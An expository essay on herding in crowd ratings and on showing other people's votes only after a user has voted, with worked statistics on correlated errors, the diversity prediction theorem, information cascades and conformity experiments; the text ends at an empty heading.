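# Showing Other People's Votes Only After a User Has Voted: Independent Judgement and Herding in Crowd Ratings

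## The herding problem and the hide-until-vote rule

Many websites ask people to judge the same thing one after another and show each newcomer the results so far. Shoppers give stars to products, forum members vote comments up or down, and amateur analysts forecast company earnings. People who see earlier judgements tend to move towards them, which economists call herding. One remedy is a hide-until-vote rule, under which the site shows a user other people's votes only after that user has voted.

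Suppose a restaurant page shows an average of 4.6 stars from nine ratings, five of them five stars and four of them four stars. A tenth diner would give her mediocre meal three stars, but she sees the 4.6, wonders whether she caught the kitchen on a bad night, and gives four. The average falls to 4.5. If the page hid the average until she had voted, she would give three and then see an average of 4.4.

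The averages on the two pages differ by only a tenth of a star, but only the page with the hidden score has her rating of her own meal alone. On the other page, her rating blends her opinion of the meal with the score she read, and nobody who studies the data later can distinguish it from the four stars of someone who had a four-star dinner. Adjusting her rating may even have been sensible, because nine strangers' meals are evidence about a restaurant, and four stars may predict the next customer's meal better than three. But the average already included those nine meals. Her own dinner was the only new information she could add, and by adjusting her rating she added only part of it.

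A vote is any recorded judgement, such as an up-vote, a star rating, a numerical estimate or a forecast. An aggregate is a single figure that a site calculates from many votes, such as a total, a mean or a median; forecasters also call it the consensus. The running score is the aggregate of the votes cast so far, as the next voter sees it. Private information is what one voter knows or has experienced and the others have not, such as the diner's mediocre meal. An independent judgement is one that a person forms without influence from the other judgements in the same aggregate. A blind vote is one that a person casts before seeing anyone else's. Some sites let people change their votes after the reveal, and the vote they end with is a revised vote.

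Herding means moving one's vote towards the votes of others and giving less weight to one's private information. Economists have often used the word for something more drastic. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes people "doing what others are doing rather than using their information", which is outright copying. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) reserve "herd" for a sequence in which everyone behaves alike from some point on, and they warn that the word has several meanings even among specialists. A herd in their sense can be right, since people who could all see one another's private information would end up agreeing on the correct choice. They use a separate term, information cascade, for a run of choices in which each person does best to ignore private information altogether. The diner who moves from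 three stars to four has done something less extreme, since a five-star scale allows a partial adjustment that a choice between two restaurants does not.

### Galton's ox and the condition of independence

Independent judgements are worth protecting because a crowd's aggregate can be surprisingly accurate. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), a short article in *Nature*, describes the classic example, from a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote on it what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Butchers and farmers took part, and so did people who were guided mostly by their own fancies. Galton borrowed the cards afterwards, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and arranged the remaining 787 in order. The middle guess was 1,207 lb, less than one per cent above the 1,198 lb that Galton reported for the ox,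 although half of the guesses fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 lb.

The crowd did better than that if judged by its mean guess. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the true weight was 1,197 lb and the median guess 1,208 lb. The published figures were off because a correction was applied to the wrong number between draft and print. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, the same as the true weight. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low, and he gave the mean only when a correspondent asked for it.

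Galton remarked that the judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", but he inferred this from the setting and could not know whether competitors had discussed their guesses. His report is good evidence that hundreds of people guessing more or less separately can get very close to the truth, though it covers only one ox. Because no second crowd guessed after seeing earlier entries, it doesn't show how much guessing separately contributed to that accuracy.

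James Surowiecki, a *New Yorker* columnist, made that link in his 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which brought the story of the ox to a large audience. He listed four conditions for a wise crowd. Its members should hold diverse opinions, each with some private information. They should be independent, so that the people around them do not determine what they think. They should be decentralised, able to specialise and draw on local knowledge. And some mechanism must aggregate their private judgements into a collective one.

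Surowiecki argued that independence keeps people's mistakes from lining up in the same direction, where averaging cannot cancel them, and makes people more likely to bring information that the rest of the group lacks. He counted interpretation and intuition as private information too, and he treated independence as a matter of degree. He went too far in writing that biased and irrational people will not make a group any dumber so long as they are independent, because that can hold only if their biases differ. If a thousand diners independently take high prices as a sign of good cooking, they will all err in the same direction.

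He also argued that, roughly speaking, cascades cause problems because some people decide before others, so he advised organisations to collect judgements at the same time, or nearly so. A website cannot make its users arrive together, but it can hide earlier votes from each of them until they have voted. A person who votes in March without seeing the votes from January is, as far as other people's votes go, in the same position as someone who voted in January.

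Banerjee's model had already given a theoretical reason to hide early choices. In it, people choose one after another, each seeing the choices made so far, and everyone can end up copying a poor early choice. Banerjee observed that people who do not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few choosers from seeing what anyone else picks. Those early choosers would lose useful hints, but later people could learn more from their decisions. How much a voter loses under a hide-until-vote rule depends on the site. A diner who has already eaten loses nothing by rating her meal without seeing other ratings, but a forecaster competing for a place on an accuracy leaderboard loses information that could improve her forecast.

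### Older rules with the same purpose

Courts dealt with a version of this problem long before websites existed. The Mishnah and the Tosefta, two ancient collections of rabbinic law, describe how a court of twenty-three judges should try a capital case. The eldest judge gave an opinion first in ordinary cases, but the junior members began in capital cases, "so that their opinion shall not be based on that of their elders", in the words of Herbert Danby's 1919 translation of *Tractate Sanhedrin*. This shielded the junior judges from the influence of their elders, but every judge after the first still heard the earlier opinions.

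The US Army used a stricter arrangement for courts-martial under the Articles of War. According to *Findings*, a chapter of its manual TM 27-255, the members of the court should discuss the evidence in inverse order of rank, without stating how they intend to vote. They must then vote by secret written ballot, so that other members' decisions don't unduly affect anyone. The junior member counts the ballots, the president announces the result to the court, and the court may then vote again. Members therefore know the overall result of the first ballot when they vote in the second, much like website users who revise a blind vote after seeing the overall rating.

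The closest precursor to the web rule is Delphi, a procedure for questioning experts that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation, were testing in the 1960s. In the procedure described in *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967), each expert answers a written questionnaire privately. The organisers summarise the answers, typically as a median and the range of the middle half, and send the summary back, asking the experts to revise their answers where appropriate. In later rounds, experts whose answers lie far from the median must justify them, and the organisers circulate the justifications and collect counter-arguments. The procedure does not push for unanimity, and some spread of opinion normally remains. Dalkey objected that ordinary committees follow whoever talks most, although studies had found no significant correlation between members' influence on the group and their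 competence in the problem.

Dalkey reported that, on questions with checkable answers, opinions usually converged from round to round and the median moved towards the truth more often than not. One of his own examples suggests that much of this may have come from reconsidering the question rather than from seeing feedback. Experimenters put twenty almanac questions to a group of 23 people and to a control group of 11 who were asked to think again without any feedback. On all but two questions the control group converged about as much as the others, and its second answers were just as accurate.

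### Three kinds of question

Researchers also tried Delphi on long-range predictions about technology and society. Dalkey wrote that all one could say about these was that opinions converged. Nobody could check at the time whether the predictions were true. The same difficulty affects any attempt to judge hidden votes, because "distortion" means different things for different kinds of question. Surowiecki put most such questions into one class, "cognition problems", which have or will have definite solutions. He included questions such as the best site for a swimming pool, where some answers are merely better than others. When weighing evidence, it helps to keep facts, forecasts and matters of taste apart.

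When the true answer is already known, as with the weight of an ox, an experimenter can immediately measure distortion, the extra error that visible votes add to the aggregate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues chose factual questions for this reason in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They paid 144 students in Zurich for good estimates of things like the length of the Swiss-Italian border, and on some questions let them see one another's answers before guessing again. They reported that even this mild influence narrowed the spread of the estimates without significantly improving the group's answer.

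Even when the true value is known, the size of a crowd's error depends on the choice of aggregate. The researchers put Switzerland's population density at 184. The students' first guesses had a median of 130 but a mean of 2,644, because a few guesses were enormous. In Plymouth, the mean had been more accurate than the median.

Anyone can score a forecast once the company announces its earnings or the match ends, as they would a guess about an ox, so distortion again means extra error. But news arrives while the votes are coming in, so a person whose Friday forecast is close to the consensus may have herded, or may just have read the same Thursday announcement as everyone else. Luck also plays a large part in any single outcome, so researchers need many settled forecasts before they can say that one way of collecting them is better than another. Da and Huang's *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*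 used many settled forecasts from Estimize, a site for earnings forecasts. According to Washington University's article *Research on the wisdom of crowds*, Estimize began hiding other users' estimates after the research showed that the consensus was more accurate when users could not see them.

Questions of quality and taste, such as how good a film is, have no true answer to compare ratings with, and Lorenz and colleagues avoided them for that reason. They pointed to earlier work on a market for songs, in which publishing the number of downloads could turn almost any song of average quality into a hit. Popularity and perceived quality had developed together, leaving no objective measure of quality. Distortion here has to mean the gap between the aggregate that a site collected and the one that similar people would have produced by voting blind. Researchers can estimate that gap by showing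 the running score to randomly chosen users and withholding it from the rest.

Such a gap shows that visible votes influence other votes. Whether the blind score is better depends on what people want it for. Someone choosing a restaurant wants to know how other people's dinners went, and blind votes serve that purpose well. But Surowiecki noted that people watch some television shows partly to talk about them with friends, and that nobody likes to eat in an empty restaurant. When other people's company is part of the product, its popularity is to some extent part of its quality, and a score that excludes popularity misses that part. Many ratings also mix fact and taste. A buyer can give a kettle three stars both because it leaks and because it is ugly.

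### Two separate claims

People who favour a hide-until-vote rule usually claim both that visible votes make the aggregate worse and that hiding them makes it better. The second claim can fail even where the first is true, because it also depends on how people use a working site. Some people who cannot see the score may leave without voting, and others may click anything to reveal it. Some will have seen the score elsewhere. And if most voters share a mistake, the aggregate will still reflect it when votes are hidden.

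The first claim is also open to dispute. People who know little about a question can learn from those who know more, and Delphi sends the experts' answers back to them so that they can do this. The harm from visible votes therefore has to be weighed against what voters learn from them, and the balance may differ for an ox's weight, a company's earnings and a film's quality. A fair test of the rule would run the same site with and without it on comparable questions, score the results against the truth where there is a true answer, and count the votes lost by hiding the score.

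## Why independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

A short calculation confirms Surowiecki's point that averaging cannot cancel errors in the same direction. It also shows how much accuracy a crowd loses when its members tend even slightly to err together.

### The error of an average

Suppose n people each estimate the answers to many questions of the same kind. A person's error on a question is their estimate minus the true value. Assume for now that each person's errors average to zero over all the questions. Let s² be one person's average squared error, or variance, so that s is their typical error. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 when the errors show no tendency to go together and 1 when they always match.

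The error of the mean is the sum of everyone's errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms in which a person's error multiplies itself, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) terms in which it multiplies someone else's, each averaging r·s². Dividing everything by n² gives

variance of the mean = s²/n + (1 − 1/n)·r·s²

As more people vote, the s²/n part of the variance of the mean shrinks towards zero, while the rest grows towards r·s². With a typical individual error s of 10 and n = 100 voters, if r, the correlation between voters' errors, is 0, the variance of the mean is 100/100 = 1, so its typical error is 1. If r is 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9 and the typical error is about 3.3.

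| Voters | Typical error of the mean, r = 0 | Typical error of the mean, r = 0.1 | Independent voters who would do as well as the r = 0.1 crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 9.9 |

Adding voters cannot bring the correlated crowd's typical error below √10, about 3.2. Each person's error has a part that the whole crowd shares and a part that is their own. With r at 0.1, the shared part has a variance of 10 and the personal part a variance of 90. Averaging a hundred votes reduces the personal variance to 0.9 but leaves the shared variance at 10.

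The last column of the table comes from n/(1 + (n − 1)·r), which never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred voters are worth about nine independent ones, and a million are worth just under ten. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) established this kind of equivalence for information sources in general and found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly when the sources depend on one another.

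According to Wallis, the statistician Karl Pearson later calculated that the 787 guesses of the weight of Galton's ox had a standard deviation (typical distance from their own mean) of 61.9 lb. If the guessers had erred independently and with no shared bias, their mean would typically have missed the true weight by 61.9/√787, or about 2 lb. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, it would typically have missed by about 21 lb. The mean matched the true weight to the pound, so this crowd probably shared very little error, though luck could also explain a single result.

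Errors that offset each other can improve an average more than independent errors do. If one person always guesses too low by exactly as much as another guesses too high, their average is perfect. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible. The best person to add may therefore be a less skilled one whose mistakes differ from everyone else's. Large crowds have little room for negative correlation, since the average correlation among a hundred people cannot fall below −1/99. Real experts also often err together. Cooke and Kallen scored experts by whether their middle estimates fell above or below the true values, and in one of the studies they examined, all the experts were positively dependent.

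### Bias that everyone has in common

The calculation so far assumed that people's errors average out to zero over many questions. Suppose instead that everyone tends to guess too high by an amount b. Every vote then contains b, and so does the mean. Its average squared error becomes

b² + s²/n + (1 − 1/n)·r·s²

where s² now measures how much each person's error varies around b. *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, gives the general form, which Ueda and Nakano published in 1996. There b is the average of the individual biases, so biases in opposite directions cancel and only the common remainder survives. The thousand diners who take high prices as a sign of good cooking have such a remainder, and it was there before any of them saw another person's rating.

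A biased crowd can still be much more accurate than its members. With b = 5 and s = 10, one person's typical error is √125, about 11.2, while the typical error of the mean of a hundred independent votes is √26, about 5.1. Davis-Stober and colleagues found this pattern in their reanalysis of a sports betting experiment, where the bettors were biased and the crowd was not especially accurate but still did better than the individuals.

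### The diversity prediction theorem

The formulas above describe averages over many questions. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised in 2007, applies to any single question, whatever caused the errors:

squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. To prove the theorem, write x for one person's estimate, m for the mean and T for the truth. Then x − T = (x − m) + (m − T), and squaring both sides gives

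(x − T)² = (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T)

When we average over everyone, the last term becomes zero because the distances above the mean balance those below it. The average squared individual error therefore equals diversity plus the squared error of the mean, and subtracting diversity from both sides gives the theorem.

Suppose the truth is 100 and four people estimate 70, 90, 110 and 150. Their mean is 105, so its squared error is 25. The squared individual errors are 900, 100, 100 and 2,500, which average 900. The squared distances from the mean are 1,225, 225, 25 and 2,025, which average 875. The difference between these two averages, 900 − 875, equals the mean's squared error of 25.

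A crowd does not always become more accurate when its diversity rises. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for arguing that large diversity implies a small error. If the person who said 150 had said 190, diversity would have risen from 875 to 2,075, but the squared error of the mean would also have risen, from 25 to 225, because the average individual error would have grown even more. The spread of a crowd's votes also does not reveal a bias that all its members share. Adding 20 to each of the four original estimates leaves diversity at 875 but raises the squared error of the mean from 25 to 625.

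*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) looked for a link between diversity and accuracy in predictions of American economic output. The predictions came from a long-running survey of professional forecasters, which about 37 economists answer in a typical quarter. Crowds with more diverse forecasts tended to be less accurate, probably because forecasters both disagree more and are further off as a group when the economy is hard to predict. The mean forecast beat every individual in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and beat most individuals in fewer than 70 per cent.

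The theorem allows the mean to be worse than most of the individual estimates, because it compares the mean's squared error with the average squared error of the individuals. If four people correctly say 100 and a fifth says 200, the mean is 120, which is worse than four of the five estimates. But its squared error of 400 is far below the average individual squared error of 2,000, which comes entirely from the fifth person's mistake.

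### Lost diversity and unequal weight

Making votes more alike does not necessarily harm the crowd. The theorem subtracts diversity, but individual errors also change when people move closer together. The table shows what happens to the four estimates if people see one another's votes and move halfway to a common point.

| What people do | Estimates | Mean | Average squared individual error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean |
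|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote blind | 70, 90, 110, 150 | 105 | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| Move halfway to the mean | 87.5, 97.5, 107.5, 127.5 | 105 | 243.75 | 218.75 | 25 |
| Move halfway to 150 | 110, 120, 130, 150 | 127.5 | 975 | 218.75 | 756.25 |
| Move halfway to 90 | 80, 90, 100, 120 | 97.5 | 225 | 218.75 | 6.25 |

When all four people move halfway to the crowd's mean, each becomes more accurate and the mean stays the same. Diversity falls by three quarters, and the average squared individual error falls by the same absolute amount, so losing diversity does not by itself harm the mean.

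Diversity falls just as far when everyone moves halfway to 150, but the mean is then 27.5 too high instead of 5. The person who said 150 counts for five eighths of the new mean, and the other three for an eighth each. This kind of harm occurs only when some votes gain extra weight, as early votes can when later voters see them in a running score. Extra weight can also improve the mean, as in the last row, where the favoured vote happens to be 90.

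Pilgrim and Becker (2024) turned this into a formula in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*. The shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations of the original estimates, equals the unevenness of people's influence (the standard deviation of the influence weights divided by their average) multiplied by the correlation between influence and estimate. In the row where everyone moves towards 150, unevenness is 0.866, the correlation is 0.878 and the standard deviation of the estimates is 29.58. Multiplying the three gives 22.5, the shift in the mean from 105 to 127.5. If influence is equal, or unequal but unrelated to people's estimates, the mean does not change.

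Pilgrim and Becker also reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published papers in which groups estimated something, usually saw or discussed one another's answers, and estimated again. Estimates became less diverse in 90 per cent of trials and more diverse in 9 per cent. Whenever diversity falls, the average squared error of individuals must improve more, or worsen less, than the squared error of the crowd. This arithmetic helps to explain why studies of individual accuracy can report benefits from discussion while studies of group accuracy report harm. In *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, Mahjabin and Baten (2025) state the general rule that the crowd gains if the improvement in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of diversity.

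Unequal weighting also reduces accuracy, even when every vote is independent. The variance of a weighted mean is s² times the sum of the squared weights. If one voter in a hundred has 30 per cent of the weight and the others split the rest equally, a typical individual error of 10 gives a typical crowd error of about 3.1. That is nearly as large as the crowd error when all votes have equal weight but individual errors have a correlation of 0.1.

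A narrower spread can mislead people consulting a crowd even when the mean does not move, because they often treat close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues ranked the twelve estimates in each group and counted how far out from the middle they had to go to enclose the true value. They had to go about one person further on each side in groups that saw other people's answers than in groups that did not.

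### Condorcet's jury theorem

The natural way to combine answers to a yes-or-no question is a majority vote, and the French mathematician Condorcet published the corresponding result in 1785. Suppose that every voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is more than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

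Suppose each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, independently of the others. Among three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single voter. This probability rises to about 75 per cent for eleven voters and 98 per cent for 101. If p is below one half, a larger group is less likely to be right.

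Voters are independent, in the sense used here, if learning that one was right does not make it more likely that another was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that secret voting cannot guarantee this, since voters who never influence each other may still rely on the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is sound on four questions out of five, where each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and misleading on the fifth, where each has only a 20 per cent chance. Each voter is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority of a large group is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding more voters does not improve on that.

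Copying can do more damage. *Jury Theorems*, a book chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a model in which each voter has the same chance of following an opinion leader instead of voting on private judgement. If private judgement is right with probability p, the majority of a very large crowd is almost certain to be right only if the chance of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six for p = 0.6. Suppose voters follow the leader a quarter of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with a probability of only 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong too. The crowd is then right only when the leader is, which is 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter using private judgement.

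### Mean, geometric mean or median

The discussion of numerical estimates so far concerns the arithmetic mean. Galton distrusted it because it gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Kao, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018, *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*). The median, the middle vote, does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest votes are. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n estimates, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and converting back. An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low therefore count as equal and opposite errors.

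The choice of average matters most when estimates are skewed. People guessing a large, unfamiliar number often get its order of magnitude wrong, and they can guess far too high but not below zero. The guesses 10, 100 and 1,000 have a median and a geometric mean of 100, but an arithmetic mean of 370. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the students' first guesses followed much the same pattern on other questions as on Switzerland's population density.

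| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murders registered in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Swiss-Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |

The arithmetic mean was too high on all six questions, and the other two aggregates were too low. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases. When the researchers compared logarithms instead, the figure was 77.1 per cent. The diversity prediction theorem holds on either scale, but a few enormous guesses can make the average squared error so large that an arithmetic mean can have a smaller squared error and still be useless.

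The median and the geometric mean limit the effect of wild guesses but don't correct a bias that most people share. Kao and colleagues asked 812 people to guess the number of objects in jars that held between 54 and 27,852. Most people guessed too low, so the median was too low for four of the five jars, while the long tail of high guesses made the mean too high for four of the five. Neither the median nor the mean was consistently more accurate. The researchers then used the pattern of errors to estimate the true number from a crowd's guesses. In simulations, their corrected aggregates were more accurate than the standard ones in 58 to 78 per cent of comparisons, and a corrected mean stayed accurate even when simulated people influenced one another. This kind of correction needs guesses from past questions with known answers, and the researchers needed about 200 such guesses when they tested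 it on their experimental data.

Skew also changes how visible votes affect the aggregate. If the people who guessed 10, 100 and 1,000 all see the mean of 370 and move halfway towards it, their estimates become 190, 235 and 685. The arithmetic mean is still 370, but the median rises from 100 to 235 and the geometric mean from 100 to about 313. Both become much less accurate if the truth is 100, but much more accurate if it is 300. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) found the same upward drift in a simulation and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on where the crowd starts.

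Unequal weight can also help with such estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) points out that a few egregious errors can dominate a plain mean. Giving extra weight to one person picked at random dilutes those errors, because that person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. The paper reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups with concentrated influence did better when the first estimates had a long tail of high guesses, and groups with evenly spread influence did better when the estimates were closer to a symmetrical bell curve. Star ratings cannot produce such long tails because the scale has a maximum, so these complications matter mainly for open-ended numerical estimates and forecasts.

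## Why people follow the votes they can see

People's reasons for following visible votes affect whom they follow and how far they move, and therefore how much those votes harm the aggregate. One shopper gives four stars because she thinks earlier buyers know something she doesn't, another because he dislikes being the odd one out, and a third because the displayed score is still on her mind. Their votes are the same, but they would react differently if the site hid the score, paid for accuracy or removed people's names.

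### Learning from earlier votes

Earlier votes carry information, so anyone who wants to be right has a good reason to use them. Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out what that hint must have been, finds that it cancels her own, and falls back on the 51 per cent. She would have gone to A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

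*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) develops a model that gives exact odds. People decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new product, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees what earlier people decided but not their signals.

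Suppose p is two thirds and Ann, Bob and Carol are first in the queue. Ann follows her signal. Bob makes the same choice if his signal agrees with hers, and if it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. Now suppose Ann and Bob both adopt the product and Carol's signal is bad. The probability that Ann and Bob would both adopt is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9 if the product is good and 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9 if it is bad. Their choices therefore make the odds 5 to 2 that the product is good. Carol's bad signal halves the odds to 5 to 4, which still favour adopting, so she adopts. She would also have adopted with a good signal, so the next person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same odds as she did. This is the start of an information cascade, in which everyone after her also adopts.

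If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals cancel and Carol decides as if she were first. When the product is good, the first two people both adopt it with probability 5/9, both reject it with probability 2/9 and split with probability 2/9. The chance that the crowd ends in the correct cascade is therefore 5/9 divided by 7/9, or about 71 per cent. In general, it is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). If Bob follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin, his choice reveals that signal, and the chance rises to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 80 per cent.

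| Chance that one signal is right | Correct cascade, ties settled by coin toss | Correct cascade, ties settled by own signal | Correct majority of 101 independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
| Two in three | 71% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | over 99.9% |

These cascade figures hold no matter how long the queue gets, because the signals of people in a cascade never become public. When signals are right two times in three, fewer than one queue in a thousand has no cascade after ten people. Looking at earlier votes raises a late voter's chance of being right from 67 to 71 per cent, so she has good reason to look. But 101 votes for a product and none against may reflect little more than the opinions of Ann and Bob.

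People in a cascade know how thin the evidence behind it is, so a little new evidence can end it. If a reviewer published one more bad signal after Ann and Bob had adopted, the odds that the product is good would fall to 5 to 4, and a person with a bad signal of her own would then reject it. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with conformity enforced by punishing dissenters, which small shocks rarely disturb. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two apart, because copying that collapses when modest new evidence arrives was probably an attempt to learn.

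Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested the theory in the laboratory. They picked one of two urns at random and asked people to guess in turn which it was. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn, which pointed to the right urn two times in three. Participants heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws, and they earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses were lopsided enough to allow one. The earlier guesses mattered only as clues to the earlier draws, so learning is the most natural explanation of the copying.

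### Why cascades need coarse votes

A choice between adopting and rejecting doesn't show how sure people are. Suppose everyone in the queue reports the probability that the product is good. With a good signal, Ann reports 67 per cent. Bob then reports 80 per cent if his signal is good and 50 per cent if it is bad. If he reports 80 per cent, Carol reports 89 per cent with a good signal and 67 per cent with a bad one. People can work out each signal from the reports, so information keeps accumulating and no cascade begins. An up-vote button is as coarse as the choice in the model, a star scale is finer, and a numerical forecast is finer still.

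Adding options does not always help, however. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose a number between 0 and 1 when the truth is either 0 or 1, and who lose the square of their error. Each has a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. If 0 and 1 are the only options, the first person follows her signal and expects to lose 0.3. If 0.5 is also an option, she chooses it whatever her signal, because it limits her loss to 0.25, and everyone after her does the same. The crowd's eventual typical error rises from about 0.39 to 0.5. With five options, it falls below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, 49 options work no better than three.

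In some economic models, people herd even when they can choose from a continuous range of options. People in Banerjee's model copy others because only the exact right answer is rewarded, so they gain nothing by adjusting a little. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) respond to the objection that herds vanish when investors can choose any amount. They argue that herds reappear once investors can also choose when to act.

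Averaging finely graded reports can also give early voters' signals too much weight. Ann's signal is part of her own report of 67 per cent, Bob's of 80 and Carol's of 89, so a site that averages the three counts Ann's signal three times and Carol's only once. Rational voters can therefore produce a badly weighted average without any cascade, even though Carol's report already sums up everything the three of them know.

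### Going along with a group

People sometimes follow a group even when they can see that it is wrong. The psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among seven to nine others and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer. The student spoke next to last. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that the 123 students tested this way gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of those 12 comparisons. A control group of 37, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, were wrong on 0.7 per cent.

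The students differed widely. About a quarter never gave a wrong answer, and about a quarter went along with the majority eight times or more. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, criticises textbooks for overemphasising the yielding and neglecting the independent answers, which were more common. He adds that uncertainty about an artificial task, and not only fear of disapproval, may explain some of the yielding.

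Asch's interviews support that reading. Some students had decided that the majority was probably right, and one told the interviewer, "I think a majority is usually right." Others saw the lines correctly throughout but could not bear to oppose the group openly. Only the second group yielded purely to social pressure. The first inferred the answer from what others said, much as Carol does, although what they could see of the lines pointed the other way.

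Asch separated the two influences in a variation of the experiment, in which the student heard the majority's answers but wrote down his own in private. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, so most of the original effect came from having to disagree aloud. That rate was still far above the control group's, and fear of speaking out cannot easily explain the difference. Anonymous star ratings are closer to this private version than to the original, unlike votes on a forum that prints each voter's name.

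The effect has lasted, though its size varies. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent. In their own experiment, with five confederates and 202 usable participants in Bern, the rate was 33 per cent. Participants also answered five yes-or-no political questions after the confederates had all given the same answer. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Everyone answered aloud, so the gap measures what people were willing to say in company and may overstate how far their opinions moved.

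### Anchoring on a number

A number can influence people's judgement even when it is uninformative and nobody has endorsed it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

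A number from a wheel of fortune gives no information about the United Nations and is nobody's opinion, so neither learning nor peer pressure explains why it shifted people's estimates. On a rating page, learning, peer pressure and anchoring can all operate together. An experimenter could separate anchoring from the other two by showing the same figure to two groups of users, telling one that it was the average of earlier votes and the other that it was random. Anchoring also limits what a warning can achieve. If a site tells users that the running score comes from only three people, they could discount it as evidence and still start their own estimate from it.

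Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) found that people resisted an anchor better when they had to think of reasons why it might be wrong. Asking voters to do this is a possible alternative to hiding the score, but it takes much more effort than clicking on a star.

### Deference and reputation

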